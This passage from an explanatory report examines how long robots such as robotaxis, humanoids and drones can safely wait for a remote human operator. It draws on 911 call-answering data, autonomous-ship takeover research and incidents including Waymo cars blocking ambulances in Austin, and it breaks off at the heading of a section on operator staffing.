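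Victoria's ambulance call-takers missed their target of answering 90% of calls within five seconds in every month from December 2020 to June 2022. HealthTimes' *Vic's triple-zero review recommendations* lists 40 potential adverse events, in which 33 patients died, linked to answering delays or other problems during part of that period. IGEM's *Review of Victoria's emergency ambulance call answer performance* (2022) explains that the state's emergency management inspector left it to the coroners to decide whether the delays caused any of the deaths. The inquest into Panagiotopoulos's death is stronger evidence for one case because it separates the wait for an answer from the ambulance response. Crews were nearby and arrived within four minutes of dispatch.

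### Hanging up and calling again

Callers who get no answer often hang up and redial. According to Charleston City Paper's *When, how to call 9-1-1* (2026), redialing in Charleston County, South Carolina, sends them to the back of the queue, and about 90% of emergency calls there get an answer within 20 seconds.

Hanging up also makes work for the center. A Massachusetts State 911 Department protocol (2019), for example, requires call-takers to redial anyone who hangs up before the call is answered. According to Urgent Communications' *In PSAPs, the small things often are the most challenging*, an abandoned call can take an extra 60 to 120 seconds to handle, and most centers in one district reported that 6% to 10% of their calls were abandoned. (A PSAP is a center that answers 911 calls.) At 8%, abandoned calls add 8 to 16 minutes of work for every 100 calls. A longer queue makes more callers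 hang up, which lengthens the queue further.

Dallas fell into this loop in 2017. Officials first suspected that T-Mobile phones were dialing 911 without their owners' knowledge, but later said a long backlog had built up because call-takers had to return abandoned calls. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile 911 Disruptions in Dallas Offer Cautionary Tale* (2017) reported that during one of the spikes, a babysitter spent half an hour on hold after a six-month-old boy fell from a bed, and the boy died. The city added 12 call-takers a day, an increase of about 25%, and asked people to stay on the line. It also considered software to separate live calls from abandoned ones, according to Urgent Communications' *Dallas to increase staffing at PSAP after 911-related deaths*.

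A center can't ignore abandoned calls, because a caller who collapsed can look the same in the queue as one who got tired of waiting. Panagiotopoulos probably lost consciousness as his first call ended. Eight seconds later, his phone dialed again, but nobody spoke, so the Telstra agent did not pass the call to the ambulance service. The service tried to return his first call at 12:57, after the crews had arrived.

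The advice to stay on the line also rests on the assumption that calls are answered in order. In Melbourne, the relative's call got through 50 seconds before the daughter's, even though the daughter had joined the queue seven minutes earlier. So the extra call brought help slightly sooner, and nobody gave up a place in the queue to make it. But it also meant that a second call-taker spent four minutes on the daughter's call, about an emergency already in the system, while another call about the same patient was still in the queue.

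### What robot centers can learn from 911

A 911 center usually can't tell a cardiac arrest from a noise complaint until someone answers, so it makes sense to answer every call quickly. The same target therefore applies to calls whose deadlines range from seconds to hours. For example, Type Investigations reported that California told Oakland to answer the vast majority of its calls within 15 seconds or risk losing funding.

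Even among ambulance responses, few are that urgent. ESO's *When Do Minutes Matter?* reports that 6% of 1.7 million incidents reviewed by the vendor and Johns Hopkins involved time-critical treatment. If a center answers 90% of 1,000 medical calls on time and the 100 late ones are a random mix, about six of the late calls will be time-critical. The center's on-time rate would still be 90% if none of the late calls were time-critical, or if sixty were.

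A robot can send its location, speed and reason for stopping with its request for help. A remote center could therefore rank requests by deadline before an operator opens any of them. That information would go unused if the center set one answer-time target for all requests, as 911 does for calls.

An important difference between callers and robots is that a caller rarely adds to the danger by waiting on the phone. The danger comes mainly from something else, such as a fire or a blocked artery. A robot stopped in a traffic lane, however, may be the only hazard on the street, and the people it endangers may not know that it has asked for help.

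## What robots do while they wait for a remote operator

Pilots and 911 callers can decide what to do while they wait, but engineers have to make most of these decisions for a robot in advance, without knowing where it will be when it needs help. Many robots therefore switch between several fallbacks. A robotaxi stuck behind a parked truck might look for a way around it, pull over if it finds none, and stop in its lane if it can't pull over.

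A fallback can make a robot safe without helping it finish its job. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots that run on learned models, treats safety and progress as separate outcomes. A car parked in front of a fallen tree may be safe, but it still needs help to get past.

The table applies the four questions about a wait to seven kinds of fallback.

| Fallback behavior | What keeps working? | What danger grows with time? | Who on the spot can act? | What ends the wait if no one answers? |
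|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | Brakes, and usually sensors and radio | Traffic hits the robot or cannot get past | Police or staff who know how to move it | Often nothing, until someone fetches the robot |
| Pull over, then stop | Driving, until the robot has parked | Little, once it has parked well | Passengers, who can get out; police | A recovery crew, which may take a while |
| Keep working on the problem | Everything, but the software is unsure what to do | Depends on where the robot is | The same people as for a stopped robot | The software finds an answer |
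| Continue slowly | Driving and sensors | The doubtful place gets closer | People nearby, who can keep clear | The robot gets there and has to stop or choose |
| Hold balance or a load using power | Motors, balance sensors and computer | The battery runs down | Trained staff, at some risk to themselves | The robot lowers itself or its load, or falls |
| Circle, return or land (drones) | Motors and navigation | The battery runs down; other aircraft come near | Usually nobody | A landing |
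| No working fallback | Perhaps only the radio | Depends on speed and place | A passer-by, if the robot has stopped | A collision, or someone removing the robot |

### Stopping and holding

Stopping works well for a robot that stays put without power and is in nobody's way, such as a wheeled robot in an empty warehouse aisle. On a road, a stopped robot won't drive into anything, but it becomes an obstacle to traffic.

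The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving-car crashes that companies reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. Sudden stops may have caused these collisions, or the drivers behind may not have been paying attention. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, which then ran robotaxis in San Francisco, over complaints of hard braking, and closed the case after the company changed its software.

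In January 2023, San Francisco officials told state regulators that, judging by 911 calls, unplanned stops in travel lanes had lasted from minutes to hours. They thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. Hours is longer than any normal wait for a remote operator, so a car stopped that long is probably waiting for someone to come and move it.

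*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven cases of this kind from news reports, a state legislative hearing and San Francisco city filings. It classifies each by whether the vehicle's perception, planning or control fell short, and suggests an improvement for each. In one, robotaxis in Austin pulled over during a storm and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In another, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck. San Francisco's transportation agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in front of buses and streetcars.

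These cases show that stopping can endanger or delay other people, but not how often it does. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing in April 2024, and some entries cover many events. Four entries are about vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still, including one that drove away from police officers during a stop. The collection leaves out stops that bothered nobody, because these rarely reach the news. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently, though they hoped it would be representative. Their table doesn't include how long each vehicle was stopped or how long its operator took to respond, so it can't be used to work out a response deadline.

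### An ambulance in Austin

One of the eleven cases is now much better documented. On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people in downtown Austin. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m., and about eight minutes later a Waymo robotaxi stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, according to The Austin Chronicle. Waymo said the car was on its way to pick up a rider, came to a blocked road and had begun a U-turn when the ambulance appeared, according to The Dallas Express.

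Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what followed. A woman pleads with the car to move. A police officer arrives about 30 seconds into the video and scans a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. He needs about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

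The officer at the scene ended the wait by following a procedure from Waymo's guide for emergency responders. Waymo's remote agents cannot drive a car, and the bystanders had little idea what to do. A law that California passed in 2024 and added to its driverless-car rules in April 2026 requires companies to let emergency officials move a driverless car and to keep a dedicated phone line open for them.

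An ambulance blocked by a stopped Waymo robotaxi found another route. Austin's ambulance chief, Robert Luckritz, said responders reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage affected any patient (Natario, 2026, *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*).

At a meeting in April, city officials described a second blockage. Minutes after the first, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five more Waymo cars lined up at an intersection, with ambulances stuck behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance, The Austin Chronicle reported. The officials' assurance about patient care at that meeting was about the first blockage, on Nueces Street.

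A car blocking an empty street at 2 a.m. might be able to wait an hour for help without harming anyone. If an ambulance turns into the street, the car may need help immediately, but it may not detect that anything has changed. A remote center therefore has to keep updating a stopped car's place in the queue after the car requests help.

It is also unclear whether more operators would have helped. Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and none of these accounts establishes whether the cars had asked for help before the police got in touch. If they hadn't, additional agents would have had no requests to answer while the ambulances waited. The delay would have been in the alert, the first part of the response time, rather than in the queue.

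People at a scene can help more if the robot understands them. An Austin police lieutenant said that driverless cars were following traffic signals more than officers' directions. Tandon and colleagues describe a system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, which is far faster than contacting a remote center. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions, and it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or when an officer is partly hidden.

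### Pulling over

A robot that pulls over is out of traffic, so it can usually wait much longer. Aurora, Waymo, Zoox and Motional told Markey that their vehicles can pull over, or reach another safe position, without contact with an operator.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that this assumes a vehicle can get off the road without guidance. A vehicle that asked for help because it could not work out how to leave its lane may be unable to do so. Waymo has prepared for a similar problem, in which a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle until it is out of the lane. According to Waymo's letter, nobody has used this procedure outside training.

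If remote help doesn't solve the problem, a Motional car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send a field crew. The crew has to travel to the car, so the stopping place must stay safe for much longer than an operator normally takes to respond, which may be only seconds.

Pulling over also means moving, which is dangerous if the robot's model of its surroundings is wrong. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped.

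The car's next move depended on how its software classified the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would stay still after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after many others. The software wrongly classified this one as a side impact. The car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged them about 20 feet, according to Cruise's later statement on the investigation.

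Tandon and colleagues cite a pedestrian pinned under a car's tire as an example of a sudden stop causing more harm. If they mean the Cruise collision, as their source suggests, the recall report supports the opposite conclusion. It identifies the error as moving after the stop, and Cruise's remedy was software that would have kept the car where it was.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with the same flaw would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

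After hitting something, a car could stay still until a remote operator has checked its camera views. That would be much safer than an immediate pullover for someone trapped underneath, but on a freeway the passengers would be waiting in a live lane. Waymo has chosen to have its cars pull over. It says in its letter that alerts asking operators to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car will pull over with or without that confirmation. It does not explain in the letter how the car checks for a person underneath.

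### Working on the problem and driving on slowly

Waymo's cars keep working on a problem while they wait, and usually solve it before an agent answers. When the software can't solve it, the car stays where it stopped, however dangerous that place is. Axios described the robotaxi on Nueces Street as stuck between two things it was trying to do at once. A time limit after which the software switches to a simpler action would at least keep that conflict from lasting indefinitely.

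Acting on a remote operator's wrong answer can be more dangerous than waiting longer. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a preliminary federal finding that a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus in January 2026 because a remote agent had wrongly told it that it could.

A robot can also give the operator more time by slowing down before it reaches the place it is unsure about. Suppose a car asks an operator about an object 200 meters ahead. At 30 mph, it reaches the object in about 15 seconds. At 15 mph it takes 30 seconds, and at 3 mph, a walking pace, about two and a half minutes. If the operator usually needs a minute, only the slowest speed leaves enough time.

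Slowing down also shortens the distance the car needs to stop. But a car moving at 3 mph where everyone else is driving at 30 is almost as much of an obstacle as a stopped one, so slowing down suits sidewalks, warehouses and parking lots better than busy roads. It also works only if the robot can still see, steer and brake, and a robot that has lost track of its position may be safer standing still.

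### Robots that need power to wait

An emergency stop on factory machinery often works by cutting the power. A wheeled cart usually stays where it is when its motors lose power, but a walking humanoid falls over.

*Physical AI* summarizes the three kinds of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the machine but keeps the power on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, but the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and a monitoring system checks that the machine is standing still.

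A falling humanoid is dangerous to anyone beside it. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that the average current model is 163 centimeters tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and warn that a robot of that weight could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. Similarly, cutting power to an arm that is holding up a heavy part may make it drop the part.

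Existing safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid has to keep working to stay safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. The four Siemens engineers designed a small factory cell in which a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, carries one-inch cubes between two workstations. If someone crosses a light beam at the open side or presses the emergency button, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio and the robot comes to a balanced standstill. It also stands still if the radio link fails, because a timer runs out when messages stop arriving. The robot is not allowed to move again until a person resets it.

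Ding and colleagues could use established methods to show how reliable the cell is up to the moment the stop command leaves the controller, but not how reliable the robot's balancing is. They therefore do not claim that the whole cell meets a certified safety level. They tentatively compare the balanced halt to a category 1 stop, but it looks more like category 2 as long as the motors stay on to keep the robot upright.

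Standing also drains the battery, so a humanoid facing a long wait would do better to sit, kneel or lie down and then switch off its motors. To get down under control, it needs the same working motors, balance sensors and computer that it needs to stand, so a robot with a dead knee motor may be unable to do it. It also needs a clear patch of floor and has to put down whatever it is holding. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed. A robot doing that could not let go of the person, and would have to start lowering the person and itself while it still had enough charge to finish.

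Whether a humanoid can stop without falling depends on what it is doing when the stop command arrives. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained software to bring a G1 robot to a stable stand and to estimate beforehand whether this would work. If the attempt would probably fail, the robot's joints would resist movement to soften the fall. In simulations from 179,650 starting positions based on recorded human movements, the robot stopped without falling 96.4% of the time. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 meters per second, but stopping became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3 meters per second.

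In a harder test, the robot received the stop command near the riskiest moment of a movement, such as part of a dance or a run. It failed in only 9 of 510 trials on the 51 easiest of the 59 movements, but it fell or failed in some other way in every trial on the three hardest.

The check on whether stopping would work was cautious. It wrongly approved 3.89% of the starts from which the robot failed to stop, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same 179,650 starts, the check approved about 113,000 of them, although the robot could have stopped in 173,259. In roughly a third of the starts where it could have stopped upright, the robot would have gone into a damped fall instead. Those falls may be acceptable in an empty test area, but not near a toddler.

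*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends that a robot always stay in a state from which it can stop safely, because a stop command can come at any time. A humanoid that depends on a remote operator would therefore have to avoid running whenever a lost connection could trigger a stop.

When a robot can't avoid falling, how it falls greatly affects the impact. In tests for *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a robot that went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than one using any of the active methods. *SafeFall* (2025) used protective movements, such as stretching out an arm, and reduced peak contact force in simulation by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. Padding also helps. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), whose tests included falls from power loss, a real humanoid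 wearing soft protectors fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. But these tests mainly measured damage to the robot, so they are weak evidence that a person underneath would be safe.

Makers of home and factory humanoids do not appear to have published what their robots do when a remote operator fails to respond. Robotaxi companies have described a plan in their letters, though the letters are vague in places. A buyer of a humanoid would need to know whether it stands, sits or falls when the connection drops, and how long it can stand before its battery runs out.

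ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, was still a working draft in January 2026, according to *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026). By June, the committee was reviewing a committee draft. The standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only industrial robots, with legs or wheels, in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict public access. A second part will deal with how companies integrate such robots into particular applications.

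The draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Both exclusions would apply to a humanoid that someone steers remotely around a home kitchen.

Drones also need power to wait. Many respond to a lost radio link by hovering, flying back to where they took off, or landing. Fixed-wing drones can't hover, so they circle. Suppose a drone has enough charge for 12 minutes of flight, needs 7 minutes to get home and should keep 2 minutes in reserve. It can hover for 3 minutes before it must turn back. The calculation is the same as for an airliner's fuel, but a drone has no pilot on board to look for somewhere else to land.

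As with a ground robot that stops, the best fallback for a drone depends on where it is. Flying home keeps it from running out of power over a crowd, but the direct route may take it toward a building or another aircraft. Landing immediately is safe over an empty field but dangerous over a highway.

### When no fallback works

All of these behaviors depend on some part of the robot still working. On October 28, 2021, the driving software shut down in a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving company, as it traveled through Fremont, California. A tiny rounding error had caused a diagnostic check to wrongly indicate that the car was not where it should be. The car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median less than two and a half seconds later, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Nobody was hurt, and Pony.ai corrected the code that evening.

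No remote operator could have prevented that crash by answering a request. At 35 mph, a car covers about 39 meters in two and a half seconds, and an operator would need longer than that just to understand what the cameras showed. So something on board has to slow the car even when the main software is off. California's rules from April 2026 require companies to describe how a vehicle will come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails and can't carry out the usual fallback.

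The Coco Robotics delivery robot on the railway crossing in Miami had far more time. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026), Guillermo Dapelo, who was walking his dogs, estimated the wait at about 15 minutes. He said that an Uber Eats delivery worker had phoned the company to report the robot's location, and that the train came within minutes. Nobody was injured.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) records that Coco later blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time. If the failure disabled the wheels, a remote operator could not have moved the robot, however quickly they answered. If the wheels still worked, remote driving might have saved it. Coco's brief explanation does not identify the part that failed, and the company has an interest in calling the failure rare.

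Although the robot's wheels had stopped working, 15 minutes was probably long enough for an operator who knew it was stuck on the tracks to call the railroad and ask it to stop or slow the trains. Neither account mentions such a call.

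## Comparing how long the robot can wait with how long the operator takes

Fifteen minutes was enough to save the robot in Miami only if, in that time, an operator could learn that it was on the tracks, understand the danger and get the train stopped. Researchers who work on autonomous ships have made a rule that compares the time available with the time an operator needs, to determine when the operator may be away from the controls.

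### The rule for autonomous ships

The rule comes from Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, and it compares two times. The response deadline, which they write as T_DL, is the minimum time that the automation can keep the operation safe in a given situation. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator can safely be away when

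T_DL > T_MR

T_DL and T_MR are both worst-case times. Suppose a ship's automation can usually manage alone for ten minutes but sometimes for only three, and its officer usually needs two minutes to get to the bridge and take over but sometimes needs five. T_DL is then three minutes and T_MR is five, so the officer should stay on the bridge, even though the automation can usually manage alone for longer than the officer takes.

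Rødseth and colleagues put T_MR at about one minute for a crew that is awake but busy, and about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. A year earlier, *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) allowed 10 minutes for someone who might be asleep and two minutes for an operator on shore who has to break off other work. The operator on shore is the closest case to a person assisting several robots. Both papers call their figures indicative, and the difference between 10 and 20 minutes shows how rough they are.

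The result of this comparison can change for a ship within the same day. Its bridge might be empty at sea on a night of good weather but fully staffed in port. A delivery robot's deadline can change just as much when it rolls from a wide sidewalk onto a railway crossing.

Rødseth and colleagues call automation "constrained" if it can calculate how long it can keep a ship safe without the operator. It can alert the operator early enough, so the operator is free to do other things until then. Partial automation can also keep a ship safe for a while, but it cannot calculate for how long, so the operator has to stay nearby and judge how long it is safe to be away.

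The difference matters when one operator serves several robots. A driverless truck going 60 mph toward a snowstorm 10 miles ahead can request help ten minutes before it arrives, and its operator can spend most of that time on other trucks. If a robot's motor may fail without warning, the operator has no such interval and can safely turn to other robots only if the robot's fallback behavior will last until the operator returns.

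A calculated deadline can also be wrong. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had misclassified the collision, so any deadline based on that classification would have been wrong.

When the automation's deadline is known, the operator's screen can display it. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes an alarm screen with a pie chart that counts down to when the ship will carry out its own proposed maneuver. The ship could also adapt to its operator's readiness level, meaning how long that person is likely to need. An operator watching one ship closely might need only seconds, but Porathe expects someone who has been busy with another vessel to need minutes. The paper does not test the concept.

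### When one request has two deadlines

Fjørtoft and Rødseth define T_DL a little differently, as the shortest time from when the automation detects a possible problem to when it must start a fallback procedure. Missing that deadline does not necessarily cause an accident, because the ship then enters a minimal risk condition, though they note that this cannot always guarantee safety.

A single request from a robot can therefore have one deadline before the fallback starts and another afterwards. The car that asks about an object 200 meters ahead at 30 mph needs about 45 meters to stop gently, at 2 meters per second squared, so it has to start braking after about 11.5 of its 15 seconds. If an operator answers before then, the car doesn't have to stop. Otherwise it stops, and how long it can safely stay there depends on the street. On a quiet street, missing the 11.5-second deadline delays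 the passengers. On a freeway, the stop itself may be dangerous, so the operator would need to answer before the car brakes.

An automatic fallback can also create a deadline. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all engine power in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. According to Porathe's reconstruction, which draws on an interim accident report and press coverage, the automation had shut down the diesel generators because oil levels were low. The shutdown protected the engines but left the ship drifting toward reefs. The crew restarted the first generator after about half an hour, when the ship was perhaps ten minutes from running aground.

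By those figures, the crew had about 40 minutes from the blackout. Sheltered water had been only half an hour away, and Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown and accept the risk to the engines. Designers of a robot's fallback face the same choice, because a stop that protects the robot may leave it somewhere it cannot wait.

### Sudden limits, growing costs and waits that do little harm

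A deadline is easier to derive by working backward from the harm, which for the robot on the crossing is a collision. If the center knows that a train is due in six minutes and that stopping it takes two minutes after a call to the railroad, the call has to come within four minutes. The danger hardly changes during those four minutes, but after that a call is too late.

The calculation is harder if nobody at the center knows the timetable. Suppose that trains come at random, one every 30 minutes on average. One may be only seconds away when the robot stops, so the strict minimum is zero. To get a usable number, someone has to decide what chance of a train arriving during the wait is acceptable:

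deadline = −30 minutes × ln(1 − accepted chance)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An accepted chance of 1% gives a deadline of about 18 seconds, and 0.1% gives less than 2 seconds. The average time until the next train is 100 times the 18-second deadline, so a center that planned around the average would take a far larger risk than it thought. Leaving the robot there for 15 minutes would carry a 39% chance of a train.

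A blocked lane delays traffic from the first minute, and the total delay grows faster than the length of the blockage. Suppose a stopped robotaxi blocks a street where ten cars arrive every minute and none can get past. After two minutes, 20 cars are waiting and their drivers have lost a combined 20 minutes. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting and their drivers have lost a combined 500 minutes. The blockage is five times as long, but the drivers lose 25 times as much time, even before counting the time the line takes to clear.

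That wait has no clear deadline, so the company or the city has to choose how much delay to accept. But the growing disruption can also reach a sudden limit. If each waiting car takes up 7 meters, the line reaches a junction 140 meters back after two minutes and starts to block the cross street. An ambulance can also make the deadline immediate, as in Austin. Tandon and colleagues also point out that police officers and firefighters have to spend time contacting remote assistance or switching off the automation when they have more urgent work.

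Like the laboratory arms, a factory robot stopped in a closed cell with its gripper empty and its power off has no safety deadline. The company can set a target response time by comparing the cost of lost output with the cost of staff. The robot would have a safety deadline if it were holding up a heavy part under power, or if someone had to enter the cell.

### The parts of the response time

T_MR, as the ship researchers define it, ends when the operator is ready to act. The full response time for a shared operator also includes the queue wait and the time the robot needs to carry out the answer:

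response time = alerting + queue wait + orientation + decision + execution

| Part | What happens | What can make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting | The robot detects that it needs help and its request reaches the center | The software does not recognize the problem |
| Queue wait | The request waits for a free operator | Several robots ask at once |
| Orientation | The operator works out what is going on around the robot | Poor camera views; a switch from a very different scene |
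| Decision | The operator chooses what the robot should do | No clear answer; a need to ask a supervisor |
| Execution | The operator enters the answer and the robot carries it out | An awkward interface; a slow robot |

Alerting is usually the shortest step, but it can be the longest if a robot does not recognize that it has a problem. The robot then sends no request, and the delay lasts until a person notices.

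If the connection is lost, there may also be no upper limit on the response time. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied this risk for inland ships steered from shore and concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as keeping a safe position or track by itself. A remotely driven robot likewise needs a fallback that works without the connection, because a second remote driver would be cut off as well.

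### How long remote assistants take

Nick, Käppler and Deml (2026), in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, measured the time taken for orientation, decision and input together. They showed 18 people videos of six real driving scenes, such as roadworks and narrow streets, in which an automated car supposedly needed help. Participants answered on a touch screen by classifying the obstacle, drawing a path for the car or tapping waypoints. From accepting a request to submitting an answer, they took 28 seconds on average when classifying, 34 when drawing and 36 when setting waypoints. These differences were not statistically significant.

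These times don't include any wait in a queue or the time a real car would need to act on the answer. Professional operators would probably be faster, since the participants had only three practice trials. But other parts of the design may have made the times too short. Everyone saw the same six scenes three times and got quicker along the way. The requests came in three blocks of six, with at most eight seconds between an answer and the next request, so participants came back from a break or another task only at the start of a block. Times also varied widely. For waypoints, the standard deviation was 15 seconds, so an answer that took over 50 seconds would not have been unusual.

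Researchers have done much more work on drivers who take back control inside their own car. In the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with an overall average of 2.7 seconds. Planning a remote center around 2.7 seconds would be a mistake, because these drivers were already sitting at the wheel and a person can grab a steering wheel before understanding the scene. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation.

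Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. They argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution. Staffing plans need to use it too, because the slow responses are the ones that miss deadlines.

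Better displays can shorten orientation, but adding more views does not always help. Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), reports that people understood a remote driving scene less well when they also had a rear-view feed. In another experiment, people who watched 360-degree video through a headset decided faster and more accurately than people who watched on a screen. Nick and colleagues' participants all gave the front camera view the highest possible relevance rating and rated most of the dashboard's vehicle data low.

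### Taking over ships

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when operators have little time. Sixteen experienced navigators and 16 regular video game players supervised a simulated passenger ferry, modeled on one built to cross a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another. The participant had to press a button to take control, then steer the ferry clear with a joystick. Depending on the session, the collision would come 20 or 60 seconds after the danger began.

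The boats collided before the participant had taken over in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more. Of the five factors in the experiment, the available time had the largest effect on takeovers. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of a boat and the ferry, about 15 meters. A boat at 5 knots covers that distance in 6 seconds, so participants given 20 seconds had about 14 to take over adequately.

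The number of ferries mattered too. In the harder condition, participants supervised three ferries in heavy traffic and had to switch the main view among them. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a 31% chance of a failed takeover in that condition. Because it had both more ferries and more traffic, the estimate does not separate their effects. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, also found that performance fell when participants supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support.

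If supervising more machines slows people down, adding robots can lengthen response time both by putting more requests in the queue and by making the operator take longer to deal with each one. A calculation that keeps orientation time fixed as the number of robots per operator rises would then underestimate response time. The experiment tested only one and three ferries, so it cannot show how quickly the effect grows.

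Thirty minutes of quiet monitoring before the emergency bored participants more than five minutes did, but had only a small effect on their performance. This is mildly reassuring, although a night shift lasts much longer. Navigators and gamers performed about equally well.

Real captains report longer times. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. On average, they estimated that getting there and understanding the situation took 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes otherwise. In the most stressful calls they could remember, they took an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available.

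Those averages leave five minutes to spare, but the captains' longest estimates for an emergency were 10 minutes, which is more than the average time available. Nine of the 47 captains estimated five minutes, during which a container ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. The captains' experience made almost no difference to their estimates.

These times come from the captains' memories and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make. Captains also have an officer there to explain the problem, while the operator of an uncrewed robot has to rely entirely on what the machine sends. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that way.

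### How much time is left for the queue

Subtracting the other parts of the response time from the deadline gives the longest acceptable queue wait. The table shows this calculation for two situations, using invented numbers.

| | Robot blocking a lane (seconds) | Robot rolling toward a busy junction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Response deadline | 90 | 15 |
| Alerting | 5 | 5 |
| Orientation | 20 | 20 |
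| Decision and execution | 20 | 20 |
| Left for the queue | 45 | none (30 too few) |

The robot in the lane can wait up to 45 seconds for a free operator. This limit applies to each request, so an average wait of 45 seconds would be far too long, because many requests would wait longer. How much individual waits vary depends on how many operators there are and how busy they are.

The 45 seconds also depend on a fairly quick operator. In Nick and colleagues' study, an operator one standard deviation slower than average would need 51 seconds to understand the scene and enter waypoints. If the robot then takes 10 seconds to carry out the answer, and alerting still takes 5, only 24 seconds are left for the queue. If a center set its staffing by the average operator, some requests would miss the deadline even when the queue was as short as planned.

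Response times also have no firm maximum that could replace the average. The controller who fell asleep at Washington National was silent for about 24 minutes, and no center could staff for a T_MR that long. A center has to choose a time that nearly all responses will meet, perhaps 99 in 100, and rely on the robot's fallback for the rest. How rare the misses need to be depends on their consequences, since a late response would lengthen the line of cars in the blocked lane but could cause a crash at the junction.

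No number of operators would be enough for the robot rolling toward the junction, because even an idle operator would be 30 seconds late. Someone already watching this robot, who needed no time for alerting or orientation, would still take 20 seconds and miss the deadline by 5.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth list this problem among their open questions, asking how the automation can take a first action before the operator is ready. If the robot could predict the problem 30 seconds earlier, an idle operator would answer just in time, but a shared operator would be idle at that moment only by luck. To leave 45 seconds for a queue, as in the blocked lane, the robot would have to ask 75 seconds earlier or be able to stop somewhere safe for that long.

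## Calculating how many robots one operator can serve

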